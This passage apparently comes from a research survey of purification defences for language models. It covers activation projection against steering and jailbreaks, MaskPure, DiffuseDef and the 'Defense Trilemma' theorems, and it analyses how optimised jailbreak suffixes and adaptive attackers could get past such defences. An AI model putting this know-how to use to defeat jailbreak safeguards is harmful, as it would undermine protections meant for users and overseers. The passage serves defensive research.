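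The procedure removed some of what made the replies incoherent but kept what made them malicious, so projection may be a poor defence. This is unsurprising, because projection makes an activation more like those produced by natural web text, which often contains villains, threats and cruelty.

The main experiments concern steering and do not test projection as a defence against jailbreaks, which could respond differently. Luo and colleagues chose a noise level that preserves meaning and applied the projection to vectors that represent a recognisable trait. An optimised suffix might depend more on unusual combinations of activation values, which the projection would remove. One could test this by projecting the activations of successful suffixes and of reworded jailbreaks, then comparing how often the model refuses each. The test would also need an attacker who knows about the projection and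 can optimise through it, since weaker tests made DiffPure look much better than it was.

The current version would have other weaknesses as a defence. It models each token's activation separately, so it cannot recognise an abnormal combination of tokens that are each normal. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes take effect through later tokens' attention to them, and a projection at one middle layer does not change attention in earlier layers. The method is also slow because the diffusion model for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it about 20 times per token takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model.

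Luo and colleagues also suggest that the diffusion model could flag unusual activations by how badly it denoises them. This method would not require assuming that natural activations form a cloud with a simple shape.

### Purifying text

Text purifiers have to work differently from image purifiers because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts. Two methods from 2024 show the main options. Both protect classifiers that assign a text to a topic or judge whether a review is positive from attacks that swap words or characters while trying to preserve the meaning.

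*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) purifies the text itself. It makes 11 copies of the input, hides a random 30% of the words in each, and has a language model fill in the gaps. A classifier then labels each copy, and the majority label becomes the final prediction. On news articles, a word-swapping attack cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 95.9% to 16.5%. With MaskPure, accuracy under attack was as high as 84.0%.

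However, part of that gain comes from hiding information from the attacker. The attack decides which words to swap by watching how the classifier's scores change. MaskPure's accuracy was 69.3% when it returned the share of votes for each label, and 84.0% when it returned a score of 1 for the winning label and 0 for the others. Both versions choose the same label from the same votes, so the difference of almost 15 percentage points does not come from purification. An attacker with a private copy of the defence could count the votes directly.

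Gietz and Kalita also give a mathematical guarantee. If a copy hides all the words that the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original text, and the classifier gives it the same label. For a text of $j$ words, of which each copy keeps $k$, the probability that a copy keeps at least one of $d$ changed words is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{j-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{j}{k}.$$

The guarantee requires the copies that hide every changed word to be enough to give the correct label a majority. When the method hides 30% of words, only 30% of copies hide any given word, so it cannot guarantee the answer against even one changed word. Yet the paper reports a median guarantee of one changed word at this setting, and of two when the method hides 70%. By the paper's own theorem, hiding 70% could guarantee the answer against only one changed word, because if two were changed, only 49% of copies would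 hide both.

A guarantee against one or two changed words would be of little use against jailbreaks, since an optimised suffix often adds about 20 tokens. Masking words might still break many suffixes in practice. Most of the gibberish prompts in *Talking Nonsense* failed when a single token changed, and with 30% masking, a 20-token suffix has about a 0.08% chance of staying intact. An attacker could then search for suffixes that still work when words are missing. The method would probably be less effective against reworded jailbreaks, because a language model would often fill the gaps with words that fit the existing framing.

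*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) purifies activations instead, using a small diffusion layer inserted between a text encoder and its classifier. The method makes ten noisy copies of the encoder's final activations, denoises each in five steps, and gives their average to the classifier. The table shows the accuracy under attack of a classifier with adversarial training, before and after adding the diffusion layer. The attacker can only query the classifier in the first row, but can use its gradients in the other two.

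| | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps, queries only | 54.7%, 84.5% | 44.2%, 82.1% |
| First gradient attack | 19.6%, 59.4% | 15.5%, 50.3% |
| Second gradient attack | 58.2%, 68.1% | 3.4%, 28.2% |

The defence helped in every case, but much less against attackers with more access. Denoising reduced the average distance between the activations of an altered text and those of the original only from 12.53 to 10.66. Without averaging the copies, accuracy in the first test on news articles fell from 84.5% to 64.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone could devise an attack specifically for DiffuseDef.

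Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, note that attackers could adapt methods from images to text, including a way to compute gradients through a purifier one segment at a time. Randomness accounted for much of DiffPure's apparent robustness, and DiffuseDef and MaskPure also add randomness, so the results above are best read as upper limits on how well they would withstand such an attack.

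### A theorem about continuous defences

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a whole class of defences must be incomplete. They consider a defence $D$ that rewrites each input before the model processes it, and a score $f(x)$ for how harmful the model's response to $x$ is. An input is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. The theorem has four assumptions:

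- The space of inputs is connected, which means it does not fall into separate pieces, and any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.
- The score changes continuously, and some inputs score below $\tau$ and others above it.
- The defence is continuous, so similar inputs lead to similar rewrites.
- The defence leaves every safe input exactly as it was.

Under these assumptions, some input $z$ has a score of exactly $\tau$ and the defence does not change it, so no such defence can bring every score below $\tau$.

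Because $D$ is continuous, the set of inputs it leaves unchanged includes its own boundary. This set contains every safe input, so it also contains every point that safe inputs approach. In a connected space, at least one such point lies outside the safe region. Its score is at most $\tau$ because safe inputs get arbitrarily close to it, and at least $\tau$ because it isn't safe, so its score is exactly $\tau$.

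For example, let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. A defence must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But the defence $D(x) = \min(x, 0.5)$ meets all the assumptions and keeps every score at or below 0.5. If a score of exactly 0.5 is harmless, this defence is perfect in practice. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing a threshold at which the model's behaviour is still benign.

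A second theorem shows when clearly unsafe inputs must remain. Let $G$ be the rate at which the score rises as one crosses the boundary at $z$ in the steepest direction. Let $K$ be the most by which the defence can stretch the distance between two inputs, and $\ell$ the most by which it changes the score per unit of distance that it moves an input. If

$$G > \ell\,(K+1),$$

then some region of inputs stays above $\tau$ after the defence. In the example, $G$, $K$ and $\ell$ are all 1, so the condition fails, as it should. It holds only if the defence moves inputs mostly in directions that do little to reduce harm.

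The experiments do not show that sensible defences have this problem. Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid of prompts that varied in how indirectly they asked for harmful content and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells, 66 were unsafe. To meet the theorem's condition with a defence that moved prompts at all, they built one that moved them almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce harm fastest. With this defence, 68 cells were unsafe, including the 3 that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe. A discontinuous defence that moved prompts up to eight steps across the grid left no unsafe cells.

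### Whether text or projection escapes the theorem

Real prompts are discrete sequences of tokens, so the space of prompts is not connected and the theorem does not apply to it directly. One of Bhatt and colleagues' two replies is that scores measured on any finite set of prompts fit some continuous function on a connected space. That is true, but the unchanged input $z$ may then be a point that matches no prompt and that no user can type.

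Their other reply is a theorem for finite sets. Suppose a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and never turns two different prompts into the same one. If it rewrote an unsafe prompt $u$ as a safe prompt $D(u)$, both $u$ and $D(u)$ would become $D(u)$, which contradicts the assumption. A complete defence must therefore merge some prompts. This hardly limits a defender, who could replace every harmful prompt with the same harmless one. A filter that blocks harmful prompts with a fixed message does much the same. The theorem does not address the difficulty of recognising which prompts are harmful.

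Activation space is connected, so the original theorem is more relevant to defences that edit activations. Projection onto the nearest typical activation may still escape the theorem because it can be discontinuous. If natural activations form two separate groups, such as the refusal and compliance basins that Finlayson and colleagues found, two nearly identical activations on either side of the midpoint are projected to different groups. The theorem then doesn't apply, but a tiny change in the activation can decide whether the model refuses. The Generative Latent Prior, by contrast, changes its output continuously with its input when the noise is fixed. Bhatt and colleagues extend their theorem to random defences and to defences that slightly change the scores of safe inputs, but the extension covers the Generative Latent Prior only if the method barely changes the score of every safe activation,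 including unusual ones.

Projection onto the typical region does not generally meet that condition, because it is designed to preserve typical activations, not safe ones. It can change a safe but unusual activation, such as one from a harmless request in a rare language, and it leaves typical harmful activations unchanged. Showing this second failure does not require the theorem. If $x$ is typical and harmful, an ideal projection gives $P(x) = x$, so the harm score stays the same whether or not the projection is continuous. Plain harmful requests already produce such activations, and the model's own refusal, rather than projection, stops them.
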